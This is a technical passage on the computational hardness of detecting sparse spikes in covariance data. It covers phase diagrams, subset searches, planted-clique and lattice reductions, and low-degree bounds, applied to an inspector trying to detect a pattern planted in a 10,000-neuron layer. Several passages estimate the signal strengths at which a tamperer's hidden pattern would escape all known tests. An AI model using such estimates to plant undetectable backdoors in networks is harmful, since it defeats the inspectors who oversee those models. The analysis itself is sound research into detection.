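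Wein draws the resulting phase diagram for n proportional to d. Write k = d^a and θ = d^b, and plot a from left to right and b from bottom to top:

- **Impossible:** b is below (a − 1)/2. This boundary is a straight line that rises from −1/2 at a = 0 to 0 at a = 1.
- **Easy:** b is above a − 1/2 or above 0. This boundary starts at the same point, rises twice as steeply until it reaches 0 at a = 1/2, and is flat from there on.
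- **Hard:** everything in between, a triangle with corners at (0, −1/2), (1/2, 0) and (1, 0).

When k is below √d, a sparser spike must be weaker to escape the known fast tests, and any constant θ is easy to detect once d is large. For instance, a spike on d^(1/4) coordinates must have θ below about d^(−1/4) to escape. When k is above √d, the boundary is flat, meaning that sparsity no longer helps any known fast test. A spike of constant strength below √(d/n) can therefore go undetected by all of them.

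The gap between the two thresholds is widest at k = √d, where they differ by a factor of d^(1/4). It narrows as k moves away from √d in either direction. When k is constant, there is little to search. When k is close to d, the spike is dense, so the eigenvalue test is about as good as any test.

### Thresholds for a layer of 10,000 neurons

A diagram of exponents omits constants and logarithms, which make a large difference for a layer with d = n = 10,000. The second column of the table below sets the constant for diagonal thresholding to 1. The fourth column comes from the sinh equation and the last from the BBP transition. Neither involves an arbitrary constant, but both are exact only in the limit of large d and n.

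| k | Diagonal thresholding, k√(log d/n) | k/√n | Best function of the entries | Eigenvalue test, √(d/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 300 | 9.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |

The logarithm matters most in the first row. There k/√n is 0.2, but the best function of the entries needs twice that, and diagonal thresholding needs three times that. If 0.2 were the actual threshold for fast tests, they would beat exhaustive search, which needs 0.22 by the constant-2 estimate. In the other two rows, diagonal thresholding is worse than the eigenvalue test by factors of about 3 and 9, so it is useful in practice only for very sparse spikes.

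The limits also leave out the margin a test needs in practice to keep its error rates low. For both error rates to be 5%, the eigenvalue test needs θ of roughly 1.2, while diagonal thresholding needs about 0.95 for k = 20 and 3.6 for k = 100.

Proved constants are far less useful than these estimates. Wang and colleagues showed that a version of the semidefinite relaxation recovers the spike's direction with an average error of at most (16√2 + 2)·k√(log d/n)/θ, where the leading factor is about 24.6 and the error is the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions. For k = 20, this bound is uninformative until θ reaches about 15, because below that it exceeds 1, the largest possible error. The eigenvalue test detects such a spike from θ just above 1.

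At this size the hard region is also much narrower than the exponents suggest. For k = 100, the two thresholds would be a factor of 10 apart according to the exponents. By the calculations in the previous section, the statistical threshold is between 0.3 and 0.65 and a fast test works from about 0.94, so the true factor is between 1.4 and 3. For k = 20, the second-moment formula shows that no test has an advantage above about 0.07 at θ = 0.17. The search provably works at 0.32, and the best function of the entries works from about 0.40. A tamperer who relies on computational hardness to hide a 20-coordinate pattern in this layer would have to choose θ between 0.17 and 0.40, and every test may fail in part of that range.

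## How much computing time the hard region demands

Ding and colleagues found an algorithm that examines ℓ coordinates at a time, where ℓ can be anything from 1, as in diagonal thresholding, to k, as in exhaustive search. A weaker spike requires a larger ℓ, so in much of the hard region the computing time needed rises gradually as the spike weakens.

### Guessing part of the support

The test has four steps:

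1. Compute the sample covariance matrix Σ̂.
2. List every vector w with exactly ℓ nonzero entries, each equal to 1/√ℓ or −1/√ℓ.
3. Compute the sample variance wᵀΣ̂w for each of them and keep the largest.
4. Answer "planted" if the largest is at least 1 + θℓ/(2k).

Suppose w hits ℓ of the k marked coordinates with the right signs. Its inner product with the spike is √(ℓ/k), so the planted data have variance 1 + θℓ/k along w. The cutoff is halfway between this and 1. On reference data, the union bound puts the largest variance at about 1 + 2√(ℓ log d/n). The signal grows in proportion to ℓ and the noise only in proportion to √ℓ, so a large enough ℓ lets the signal overtake the noise. This happens at about

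ℓ = 4k² log d/(nθ²).

Ding and colleagues' theorem has 25 instead of 4 and requires ℓ ≤ k when θ ≤ 1. Up to constants, ℓ = 1 gives the requirement for diagonal thresholding, and ℓ = k gives the one for exhaustive search. Between these values, doubling ℓ lowers the smallest detectable θ by a factor of √2.

The running time grows with the number of candidates, which is C(d,ℓ)·2^(ℓ−1) if w and −w count as one. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the running time is exp(k²/(nθ²)), compared with exp(k) for exhaustive search.

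A second version recovers the spike by splitting the data into halves. It finds the best w on the first half, subtracts the identity from the second half's sample covariance matrix, and multiplies the result by w. Every marked coordinate is correlated with a good partial guess, so the large entries of the product identify the whole support. The constant in this theorem is 10,000 instead of 25.

With n proportional to d, k = d^a and θ = d^b, as in the phase diagram, the running time is roughly exp(d^(2a−1−2b)). A spike of constant strength on d^0.6 coordinates takes time exp(d^0.2), compared with exp(d^0.6) for exhaustive search. Ben Arous, Wein and Zadik (2020) conjecture in *Free Energy Wells and Overlap Gap Property in Sparse PCA* that, for a closely related model, no algorithm for exact recovery improves the exponent by more than logarithmic factors. Lower bounds for polynomial tests also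 match this running time.

### Two patterns in a layer of 10,000 neurons

Take d = n = 10,000 and θ = 0.5, and drop all constants and logarithms, so that ℓ is simply k²/(nθ²).

| k | ℓ | Subsets of ℓ coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 300 | 36 | about 10¹⁰² |

A machine that checked a billion subsets per second would finish the first search in five days. The second search would take about 10⁸⁴ seconds even at 10¹⁸ subsets per second. Tripling the number of marked coordinates therefore makes a feasible search infeasible. On these figures, a large computer could solve a formally hard instance near the threshold.

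However, the dropped factors matter a great deal at this size. With k = 100, a correct guess of four coordinates has a variance of 1.02, while the largest four-coordinate variance in pure noise is about 1.12. The signal's variance doesn't match the noise maximum until ℓ reaches about 100, which is the entire support, and even then the comparison is borderline. The proved guarantee needs a still larger ℓ of 921, because of its constant of 25. The figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ is therefore a good illustration of how computing time scales but a poor estimate of the time this search would take.

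For k = 300, the trouble is more basic. The second-moment formula gives E[L²] of about 1.16, so no test of any kind has an advantage above roughly 0.2. At this size the pattern is below the statistical threshold for reliable detection, and more computing time can't help. (This suits the tamperer even better.)

### Searches that people have run

These calculations are somewhat unfair to partial search, because the proof gives the algorithm credit for only one correct guess, when planted data contain C(k,ℓ) of them. A practical search can also make better use of each guess. Holtzman, Soffer and Vilenchik (2019), in *A greedy anytime algorithm for sparse PCA*, start from every possible "seed" of ℓ coordinates and complete each one greedily:

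1. Score every other coordinate by its covariances with the seed.
2. Add the k − ℓ coordinates with the highest scores.
3. Among all the completed sets, keep the one whose block of Σ̂ has the largest eigenvalue.

Their theorem again requires a seed size of order k² log n/(nθ²). It covers only spikes with positive entries, but the simulations also use random signs. In one simulation with d = n = 1,000, k = 8 and θ = 0.5, seeds of one or two coordinates gave more accurate answers than diagonal thresholding, covariance thresholding and a regression-based method, and seeds of three did better still. There are about 1.7 × 10⁸ seeds of three coordinates, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁹ complete supports, and the search ran on 90 processor cores. An exhaustive search stopped after the same time did worse.

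This example is at the edge of the hard region. The sinh equation from the previous section puts the transition for the best function of the entries at θ = 0.47. So the simulation is evidence that extra computing time helps where the fast methods have become unreliable, which is a weaker result than solving an instance where they fail completely. The seeded searches also never found the whole support. However, the theory may overstate the seed size needed. Other simulations by Holtzman and colleagues, with d = n = 20,000, suggest that a single-coordinate seed is enough for exact recovery up to the computational threshold, while their theorem requires a seed of order log n.

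The case of k close to √d needed a different idea. There, covariance thresholding has no log d in its requirement but the subset search does, so the search has to set ℓ to at least log d just to gain a constant factor. That makes the running time d^(O(log d)), and (10,000)^(log 10,000) is already about 10³⁷. Novikov (2023), in *Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding*, removed this obstacle for n at least of order d with the algorithm mentioned in the previous section, whose parameter t trades running time for sensitivity. It needs θ of order

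(k/√(tn)) · √log(2 + td/k²).

However, we can infer little about the layer above from the theorem. It requires k to be at least a constant times t log² d, and log² d is already 85 when d = 10,000.

### The jump for dense spikes

If k is below √d, a spike leaves the easy region by crossing the sloping side of the triangle in the phase diagram. The exponent 2a − 1 − 2b is zero on that line and rises steadily below it, so a slightly weaker spike takes slightly more computing time to detect. If k is above √d, the spike crosses the flat side, where the eigenvalue test stops working, and the exponent jumps from zero to 2a − 1.

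The jump is largest when the spike occupies a fixed fraction of the coordinates (a = 1). According to *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019), exhaustive search can beat the eigenvalue test if this fraction is below about 9%. But any test that beats it is expected to need time exp(d^(1−o(1))), nearly exponential in d. The calculation is for a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise plus a spike, and Ding and colleagues describe the same behaviour for covariance matrices.

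An order-p tensor is an array with p indices, so a matrix has order 2. For dense spikes in tensors, *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* predicts that an algorithm with about d^D steps needs a signal strength proportional to D^(−(p−2)/4). With p = 3, making D sixteen times as large halves the required strength. For matrices, however, the exponent is zero, so extra time does not lower the required strength until the running time is nearly exponential.

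For sparse spikes, the trade-off between computing time and signal strength is gradual for tensors of every order. *The Complexity of Sparse Tensor PCA* (Choo and d'Orsi, 2021) gives an algorithm that searches subsets of t coordinates. For fixed order p, the signal strength the algorithm needs falls as t^(−(p−1)/2), which is 1/√t for matrices, as before, and 1/t for order 3.

All this concerns strong detection. Just below the eigenvalue transition, fast tests still do better than guessing, and Moitra and Wein (2023), in *Precise Error Rates for Computationally Efficient Testing*, asked exactly how much better. They studied the symmetric-matrix model with a fixed fraction of nonzero coordinates. Write r for the signal strength as a fraction of the transition strength, which in the covariance model is θ√(n/d). The best known fast test adds up a certain function of all the eigenvalues. Its result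 is approximately normal on both kinds of data, and a spike shifts the mean by

√( ½ log(1/(1 − r²)) )

standard deviations. The best cutoff then has an advantage of 0.15 at r = 0.5, 0.35 at r = 0.9 and 0.52 at r = 0.99. Assuming a strengthened hardness conjecture, Moitra and Wein showed that any test with a better trade-off between false alarms and misses needs nearly exponential time.

Nagda and Wein (2026), in *From Weak to Strong Testing in Gaussian Models*, replaced that assumption with a more familiar one. They proved that anyone with a test that beats this trade-off by a fixed amount, even at a single false alarm rate, could convert it into a strong test for slightly stronger spikes. The conversion multiplies the running time by only slightly more than a polynomial factor. So if strong detection below the transition takes nearly exponential time, as most researchers believe, so does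 any noticeable improvement on the eigenvalue sum.

In a particular layer, the distinction between sparse and dense is unclear. If a pattern occupies 300 of d = 10,000 inputs, its size can be described as 0.03d, a fixed fraction of the coordinates, or as d^0.62, a fraction that vanishes as d grows. The subset search takes the same time under either description. With n = d and a fraction of 0.03, k²/(nθ²) equals 0.0009·d/θ², which is proportional to d but is only 36 for this layer when θ = 0.5.

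### Security at a fixed size

Cryptographers judge a key size by how many operations the best known attack would need. A common target is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. By the optimistic count of subsets in the table, the pattern with k = 100 would offer about 49 bits of security and the pattern with k = 300 about 340, but the dropped constants make both figures unreliable. A cryptographer can lengthen the key if the security margin is too small, but someone tampering with a layer can vary only k and θ, because the network's architecture fixes d and n.

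The standard of success also differs. Even a proof that rules out fast weak detection shows only that every fast test's advantage tends to zero, not how quickly. An advantage of 1/log d would be consistent with such a proof, and for d = 10,000 that is 0.11, far from negligible.

In both cases in the table, summing the squared entries has an advantage of about 0.14, which doesn't shrink as d and n grow together.

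Making the spike fainter helps, but not enough to satisfy a cryptographer. For small θ, the sum of squares has an advantage of about 0.28·θ√(n/d). The planter, who knows v, needs θ of at least about √(2/n) to detect the mark in a single layer. Substituting that value leaves everyone else with an advantage of about

0.4/√d,

whatever n and k are. For d = 10,000 this is 0.004, which is useless against one network. It is still only a fixed power of 1/d, so it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an inspector could turn it into a reliable verdict by pooling on the order of 60,000 networks from the same supplier.

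The rescaling that defeats diagonal thresholding would also defeat this test, but a hardness result for the spiked model wouldn't automatically apply to the rescaled weights.

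## Hardness derived from the planted clique problem

No one has proved that fast algorithms fail in the hard region. As Wein points out, such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. Researchers can instead prove conditional results, which show that a fast algorithm for detecting the spike would give a fast algorithm for another problem that no one has solved quickly despite decades of attempts. For sparse PCA, that problem is nearly always planted clique.

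### Cliques in random graphs

The planted clique problem is to tell two kinds of random graph apart. In a reference graph on N vertices, a separate fair coin toss for each pair of vertices decides whether an edge joins them. A planted graph is a reference graph with every missing edge added between K randomly chosen vertices, so that they form a clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other.

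Chance alone produces small cliques. A given set of K vertices is a clique with probability 2^(−K(K−1)/2), so a reference graph contains C(N,K)·2^(−K(K−1)/2) cliques of size K on average. For N = 10,000 this is about 12 when K = 21 and 0.0025 when K = 22, so a clique of 22 vertices is almost certainly planted. For large N, the largest natural clique has close to 2 log₂ N vertices, and this is the statistical limit. (The convergence is slow. The formula gives 26.6 for N = 10,000.)

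Fast algorithms need much larger cliques. The simplest test counts edges. Planting the clique adds about K²/4 edges, while the count in a reference graph has a standard deviation of about N/(2√2). At K = √N the shift is 0.71 standard deviations, which gives the test an advantage of 0.28. Summing the squared entries of the data gives the same figures when θ = 1 and n = d.

Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, review the alternatives, some of which resemble the tests for sparse PCA. Picking the vertices with the most edges works for K of order √(N log N), which includes an extra logarithm like the one in diagonal thresholding. Using eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, the N × N table of which pairs are joined, removes the logarithm and works for K of order √N. A message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates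 an estimate for each vertex from the estimates for the others, works for K down to 0.61√N and takes roughly N² steps. Their own method counts small subgraphs and finds cliques larger than 0.332√N in about the time it takes to multiply two N × N matrices.

Extra computing time can lower the constant further. If N = 10,000 and K = 40, an algorithm can start by guessing four vertices of the clique. Their common neighbours include the other 36 clique members but only about a sixteenth of the remaining vertices. The resulting graph has about 660 vertices, and its planted clique of 36 is easy to find because it is 1.4 times the square root of that number. A random set of four vertices lies inside the clique about once in 4.6 billion draws, so the search is feasible. But each halving of K/√N multiplies the running time by roughly N, so no fixed power of N is enough time for this method to find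 cliques of size N^0.49.

The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a planted clique much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. In the formal version that Brennan and Bresler use, if K is at most N^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, the two error rates of any polynomial-time test add up to at least 1 in the limit, so its advantage over guessing tends to zero. The evidence is the long record of failed attempts to find such an algorithm, together with proofs that several particular kinds of algorithm fail.

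As with sparse PCA, the gap is small at ordinary sizes. For N = 10,000, it runs from 22 vertices to about 33, if Kunisky and Mao's asymptotic guarantee holds at that size. The gap is much wider for N = 10¹², where 2 log₂ N is 80 and √N is a million.

### What a reduction has to preserve

A reduction is a fast procedure that converts instances of one problem into instances of another. The earlier argument that the best support is hard to find for arbitrary matrices used a worst-case reduction. Such a reduction only has to preserve the right answer, so it doesn't establish that the problem is hard on random data.

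An average-case reduction has to reproduce whole distributions:

- It must turn a reference graph into n independent vectors from N(0, I).
- It must turn a planted graph into n independent vectors from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), for a random k-sparse v.

The same steps must do both, without any information about which kind of graph came in or where its clique is.

Small discrepancies are tolerable. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest advantage that any test, fast or slow, has in telling them apart. Suppose the converted graphs are within distance ε₀ of the reference data and ε₁ of the planted data. Then a spike test with advantage a yields a clique test with advantage at least

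a − ε₀ − ε₁,

which converts the graph and runs the spike test on the result. The two running times add up, so if both steps are fast, the clique test is fast too. If the conjecture holds and both discrepancies tend to zero, every fast spike test must therefore have an advantage that tends to zero.

This argument covers every fast algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. Bresler and Harbuzova (2025), in *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation*, regard this as the main attraction of reductions, because hardness results for one class of algorithms have to be proved again whenever a new class becomes important.

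The difficulty is converting coin flips into vectors without weakening the signal. If the resulting θ is well below the computational threshold, the reduction proves hardness in only part of the hard region, or none of it.

### From a graph to a set of vectors

Berthet and Rigollet gave the first reduction that applies to every polynomial-time test for sparse PCA. It has five steps:

1. Pick n vertices at random to represent the vectors, and N/2 of the others to represent coordinates. Keep only the edges between the two groups.
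2. Add new coordinates until there are d, tossing a coin for each possible edge between a new coordinate and a vector.
3. Shuffle the order of the coordinates and of the vectors.
4. Write +1 for every edge and −1 for every missing edge, so that each vector becomes a list of d signs.
5. For each vector, toss a coin and, on tails, reverse all its signs.

The first step ensures that no coin flip appears twice, as it would in the full, symmetric adjacency matrix. The last step makes the mean of every coordinate zero. Without it, vectors from the clique would have +1 on every clique coordinate, and averaging the vectors could reveal the clique.

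A reference graph produces independent fair signs, with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. In a planted graph, about a fraction K/N of the vectors come from clique vertices, and each of these has the same sign on all the clique coordinates. Let v spread its weight equally over k of those coordinates. For a clique vector, (v·x)² equals k, while for the others it averages 1. The overall variance along v is therefore

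1 + (k − 1)K/N,

which makes θ equal to (k − 1)K/N. If N is proportional to n and K is just below √N, then θ is of order k/√n, the computational threshold for sparse spikes.

Berthet and Rigollet conclude that, if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test reliably detects spikes of strength √(k^α/n) for any α below 2. Known polynomial-time tests need a strength of about √(k² log d/n), so they are optimal up to an arbitrarily small power of k. The theorem requires that n < d, that k be at most d^0.49, and that k grow at least as fast as some small power of n.

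However, the vectors this reduction produces are not Gaussian. If k = 100 and the clique contains 1% of the vertices, then one vector in a hundred has variance 100 along v and the others have variance 1. In the spiked model with the same θ of about 1, every vector has variance 2 along v. Berthet and Rigollet deal with this by requiring the test to work for every distribution whose sample variances concentrate about as well as those of Gaussian data, a class that includes lists of signs. Their theorem rules out fast tests that work for the whole class, but a fast test that works only for Gaussian data, such as untampered random weights, would not contradict it.

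The theorem also applies only to enormous data sets. With a tolerance of 5%, the proof as written requires N to be at least 1,600n and K to be at least 4kN/n. For k = 100, a clique of that minimum size is smaller than √N only when n is above about 256 million.

Wang and colleagues extended the argument from detection to estimating the spike, starting from a much weaker clique hypothesis. The classes in the earlier reduction were too closely tailored to testing, so they defined a new one, in which the sample variances along all sparse directions stay close to the true variances. This class is still wider than the Gaussian model. For every α between 0 and 1, they found a range of sample sizes where the worst-case error of any polynomial-time estimator exceeds √(k^(1+α) log d/(nθ²)) by a factor that grows without limit. The best possible error has k in place of k^(1+α). With enough data, a modified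 semidefinite relaxation reaches that error, at least for some distributions.

### Reaching the Gaussian spike

According to Brennan and Bresler, Gao, Ma and Zhou (2017) were the first to prove hardness for the spiked model with exactly Gaussian noise. Converting to Gaussian data weakened the signal, so their result covers θ only up to about k²/n instead of k/√n. The two bounds agree when k is close to √n, where both are close to 1. At k = n^0.4, the reduction proves hardness only up to about θ = n^(−0.2), while fast tests need about n^(−0.1). Below k = n^(1/3), k²/n is less than the statistical threshold, so the reduction shows no gap.

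Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2018) reached the same k²/n by a different reduction, which uses random rotations. Their reduction applies to a single planted distribution, as in the detection problem defined at the start, whereas Gao, Ma and Zhou considered tests that must work for a whole set of planted distributions. They also settled the case of wide spikes (k above √n), proving hardness for θ up to about 1 when d is at most proportional to n. If d and n are of the same order, the eigenvalue test starts to succeed at about that θ.

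Brennan and Bresler then identified why the earlier reductions lost signal. Those reductions all turned rows of the adjacency matrix directly into data vectors. A planted clique marks a block of the matrix, so it has structure across both rows and columns, but data vectors are independent of each other and have structure only across coordinates. A direct conversion therefore has to destroy the structure across rows.

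The sample covariance matrix matches the adjacency matrix much better, because a spike marks a k × k block of it. If edges are written as ±1, the marked entries of the adjacency matrix have mean 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. The marked entries of Σ̂ have mean θ/k and the noise has standard deviation 1/√n. Setting the two ratios of mean to standard deviation equal gives θ = k/√n, the computational threshold.

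Their reduction carries this out as follows:

1. Split the graph into several independent copies, each with a slightly weaker signal.
2. Supply the missing diagonal by hiding the adjacency matrix inside a larger matrix. (A spike raises the variances on the diagonal, but a graph has no edges from a vertex to itself.)
3. Convert the coin flips into Gaussian numbers, and combine the copies into a matrix distributed almost exactly like a sample covariance matrix.
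4. Take the square root of this matrix and multiply it by part of a random rotation, which produces n vectors with the right distribution.
5. Add coordinates of pure noise until there are d.

The third step needs care because the entries of a sample covariance matrix depend on each other. On reference data, this dependence becomes negligible only when n is much larger than the cube of the number of coordinates. The number of vertices N in the graph can therefore be at most about n^(1/3), so a clique of size N^α becomes a spike with k at most about n^(α/3).

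This limit requires only a weak assumption. For any α between 0 and 1/2, if cliques smaller than N^α are hard to detect, then no polynomial-time test detects spikes much weaker than k/√n, for any k up to order n^(α/3) and d^α. If someone found a fast algorithm for cliques of size N^0.3, the result would still hold for k up to n^0.1, provided that smaller cliques remained hard to detect. A slightly better fast test for very sparse spikes would mean that fast algorithms can find cliques smaller than any fixed power of N. Brennan and Bresler prove this for spikes with positive entries, but it also holds for random signs, because anyone can multiply each coordinate by a random sign.

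A second theorem covers all sparsities but assumes the full planted clique conjecture, for clique sizes up to √N. Its proof starts at k = √n and θ = 1, the only point where random rotations lose nothing. Discarding coordinates at random shrinks k and θ by the same factor, so the problem stays on the line θ = k/√n as k falls. Because the number of spike coordinates that survive is random, the theorem applies to a slightly looser Gaussian model in which k and θ may vary a little. For wide spikes, the proof uses the 2018 result.

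Bresler and Harbuzova consider n of at least order d. They report that reductions now cover the entire hard region when n is of the same order as d or is at least d³. For n between these, the reductions cover only k up to about n^(1/6). A layer with as many neurons as inputs has n of the same order as d, so the reductions cover its entire hard region.

Bresler and Harbuzova also built a reduction in the opposite direction, from the spiked covariance model to a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise plus a spike. The reduction makes two noisier copies of the data, turns one into a set of perpendicular vectors, and multiplies the result by the other copy. This removes the dependence between the noise entries and keeps the spike. Together with the earlier reductions, it shows that the two models have equivalent computational thresholds when n is of order d or at least d³. This equivalence gives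 some reason to trust the earlier sections' symmetric-matrix results for covariance matrices too, but it matches thresholds only as powers of d, not their exact constants.

### Weak points of the assumption

All of these results depend on a conjecture that even a proof that P differs from NP would not establish, because such a proof would concern only worst-case graphs. The reductions also run only from cliques to spikes, so a fast clique algorithm would remove this evidence for hardness without giving anyone a way to detect spikes. This is less of a worry for very sparse spikes, because Brennan and Bresler's first theorem also works for a planted dense subgraph, where the planted vertices are only more likely than others to be joined. An algebraic trick that needs a perfect clique would therefore not undermine the theorem.

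Another objection is that planted clique is not very hard. Checking every set of about 2 log₂ N vertices will reveal any planted clique larger than that. This takes N^(O(log N)) steps, a quasi-polynomial running time, which grows faster than any fixed power of N but far more slowly than an exponential. Wein calls planted clique "among the easiest of the hard problems" and suggests this may be why it works so well as a starting point for reductions.

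A polynomial-time reduction from planted clique shows only that the spike problem is at least as hard as planted clique. Because a known algorithm solves planted clique in quasi-polynomial time, the reduction can establish at most a quasi-polynomial lower bound. The best known search for a spike of constant strength on d^0.6 coordinates takes longer, exp(d^0.2), and showing that this much time is necessary would require a different kind of evidence.

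The cap is low by cryptographic standards. A reference graph with 10,000 vertices contains about 2 × 10²⁰ cliques of all sizes, so an algorithm that lists them all needs around 2⁶⁸ steps, far short of the usual target of 2¹²⁸. The graphs in the reductions can be much smaller. In Brennan and Bresler's first theorem, n = 10,000 vectors correspond to a graph of about 22 vertices if one ignores constants, which a laptop can search almost instantly.

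The assumption also fails to meet the cryptographic standard, which requires the advantage to be negligible. Counting edges has an advantage of about 0.28·K²/N, which is small when K is well below √N but is always at least a constant divided by N, so it is never negligible. The inequality a − ε₀ − ε₁ therefore cannot limit a spike test's advantage to less than that of counting edges. The conjecture rules out fast weak detection, but a direct reduction from planted clique cannot prove computational indistinguishability.

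### A hidden direction that rests on lattices

A different hidden-direction problem is based on the hardness of lattice problems, which cryptographers trust more than the hardness of planted clique. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and a typical lattice problem is to find a nonzero lattice vector that is close to the shortest possible. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret vector of integers from many linear equations modulo some number q, each with a small error.

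Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the integers with Gaussian vectors. Each sample consists of a d-dimensional Gaussian vector y and the number

z = γ(y·w) + noise (mod 1),

where w is a secret unit vector, γ is a known scale, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part remains. The task is to tell such samples from ones in which z is uniformly random.

In a closely related version, the data include only the vectors whose z would be close to 0. These vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to w, which Bruna and colleagues call "Gaussian pancakes". The data look like ordinary Gaussian noise in every direction perpendicular to w. The layers are about 1/γ apart, and the hardness theorem requires γ to be at least 2√d, so for d = 10,000 the layers are at most about an eightieth of a standard deviation apart.

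Unlike a spike, w is generally not sparse, and the layers barely change the variance along it. The sample covariance matrix eventually reveals w, but this takes time exp(γ²), which is at least exponential in d when γ is 2√d or more.

Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast test for random pancakes, in either version, would yield a fast quantum algorithm for approximating lattice problems, even on the hardest lattices. Planted clique has no comparable guarantee, because nobody has shown that its typical instances are as hard as the worst ones. The lattice result also uses the cryptographic standard, under which any non-negligible advantage counts as success. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) reduces ordinary LWE to continuous LWE, which gives a worst-case guarantee that doesn't rely on a quantum algorithm.

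The hardness depends on the noise. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) shows that without noise, when the pancakes have no thickness, the standard lattice algorithm LLL recovers w exactly from d + 1 samples. With noise of only 1 divided by a power of d, even detection is hard under the lattice assumption.

These guarantees don't extend to sparse PCA. The pancakes are hard to detect because their covariance matrix is almost the same as that of pure noise, whereas a spike changes the covariance matrix by definition. Goldwasser and colleagues use both assumptions, but for different kinds of network.

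In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. Module lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the results before their release. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems that use either kind of lattice. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography on unstructured lattices.

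The assumption behind continuous LWE therefore still holds, because it requires only that some lattices be hard, and a fast algorithm for a special family does not affect the others. CIRG expects the attack to improve, however. If a fast quantum algorithm ever worked for all lattices, the theorem of Bruna and colleagues would no longer be evidence of hardness, because it shows only that a fast test would yield such an algorithm. The classical reduction would still be evidence against fast tests on ordinary computers, as long as lattice problems remained hard for those computers.

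## Hardness proved for limited classes of algorithm

Hardness results based on reductions apply to every fast algorithm but depend on a conjecture. Researchers have also proved hardness without unproven assumptions, but only for certain kinds of algorithm. For the sparse spike, the most precise of these results concern low-degree polynomials.

### The low-degree advantage

Suppose a test computes a polynomial f of the nd entries of the data and answers "planted" if the result is large. The sum of all the squared entries, for example, is a polynomial of degree 2. A useful f has a high mean on planted data but stays small on reference data. The low-degree advantage measures how well the best polynomial of degree at most D does this:

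Adv(D) = max over f of E_planted[f] / √(E_ref[f²]).

Adv(D) is different from the distinguishing advantage of a test. It is at least 1, because the constant polynomial f = 1 gives a ratio of 1. If we subtract a constant from f so that its mean on reference data is zero, the ratio becomes the number of reference standard deviations by which the spike moves the mean of f. The largest such shift is √(Adv(D)² − 1).

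The maximum has an exact expression in terms of the likelihood ratio L, the planted density divided by the reference density. For any polynomial f,

E_planted[f] = E_ref[f·L].

Now split L into two parts. One part, L≤D, is the polynomial of degree at most D that is closest to L in mean square on reference data. The other part is the remainder, and its product with any polynomial of degree at most D has mean zero. Only L≤D therefore matters, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

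E_planted[f] = E_ref[f·L≤D] ≤ √(E_ref[f²]) · √(E_ref[(L≤D)²]).

The two sides are equal when f = L≤D, so the truncated likelihood ratio L≤D is the best polynomial, and its norm, √(E_ref[(L≤D)²]), is the low-degree advantage. Removing the limit on D gives √(E[L²]), the quantity used earlier to bound all tests, fast or slow.

A polynomial strongly separates the two distributions if the gap between its two means grows without limit relative to its standard deviation on both kinds of data. Weak separation requires only a gap comparable to the standard deviations. Wein explains that if Adv(D) stays bounded as d grows, no polynomial of degree D achieves strong separation, and if Adv(D) tends to 1, none achieves weak separation either. Neither result excludes a polynomial that has a badly behaved mean or variance but still gives the right answer when a test applies a cutoff to its value. Wein lists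 this case as an open problem.

### Where the two barriers come from

For the spiked model, the second moment was E[(1 − θ²(v·v′)²)^(−n/2)], where v and v′ are two independent random spikes. Ding and colleagues use the low-degree version, which expands the bracket as a power series and stops early:

Adv(D)² = Σ c_j · θ^(2j) · E[(v·v′)^(2j)], for j from 0 to D/2.

The coefficient c_j is close to (n/2)^j / j! when j is small compared with √n.

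The term with j = 1 is nθ²/(2d), the square of the shift that the sum of squared entries achieves. That sum is a crude test, but it is the best polynomial of degree 2 for a spike with random signs.

For the higher terms, let s be the number of shared coordinates on which v and v′ have the same sign, minus the number on which their signs differ. Then v·v′ = s/k, and a pair with this overlap contributes about

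Σ (nθ²s²/(2k²))^j / j!, for j from 0 to D/2.

Without the limit on j, the sum would be exp(nθ²s²/(2k²)). But the largest terms are near j = nθ²s²/(2k²), so the limit removes most of the sum once |s| is above about (k/θ)√(D/n). This reduces the contribution of the rare pairs with large overlaps, which made the full second moment blow up.

When k is well below √d, two random supports usually share no coordinates, and each shared coordinate multiplies the probability by about k²/d. Sharing one coordinate also multiplies the contribution by exp(nθ²/(2k²)). This factor is of order 1 when θ is of order k/√n, and it doesn't offset the lower probability until θ is about (k/√n)·√(2 log(d/k²)). Large overlaps of s coordinates would eventually outweigh their low probability, because the exponent grows like s² while the logarithm of the probability falls only roughly in proportion to s. The degree limit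 D removes these overlaps before they reach that point, as long as D is below about k²/(nθ²).

When k is well above √d, the supports share about k²/d coordinates, with signs that mostly cancel. The overlap v·v′ is then roughly normal with variance 1/d, whatever k is, and typical pairs give

Adv(D)² ≈ 1/√(1 − nθ²/d).

This is finite only for θ below √(d/n), the threshold of the eigenvalue test, so one calculation gives both sides of the hard region's boundary.

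Ding and colleagues made this rigorous for n proportional to d and D much smaller than d. They proved that Adv(D) stays bounded if θ√(n/d) stays below 1/√3 and

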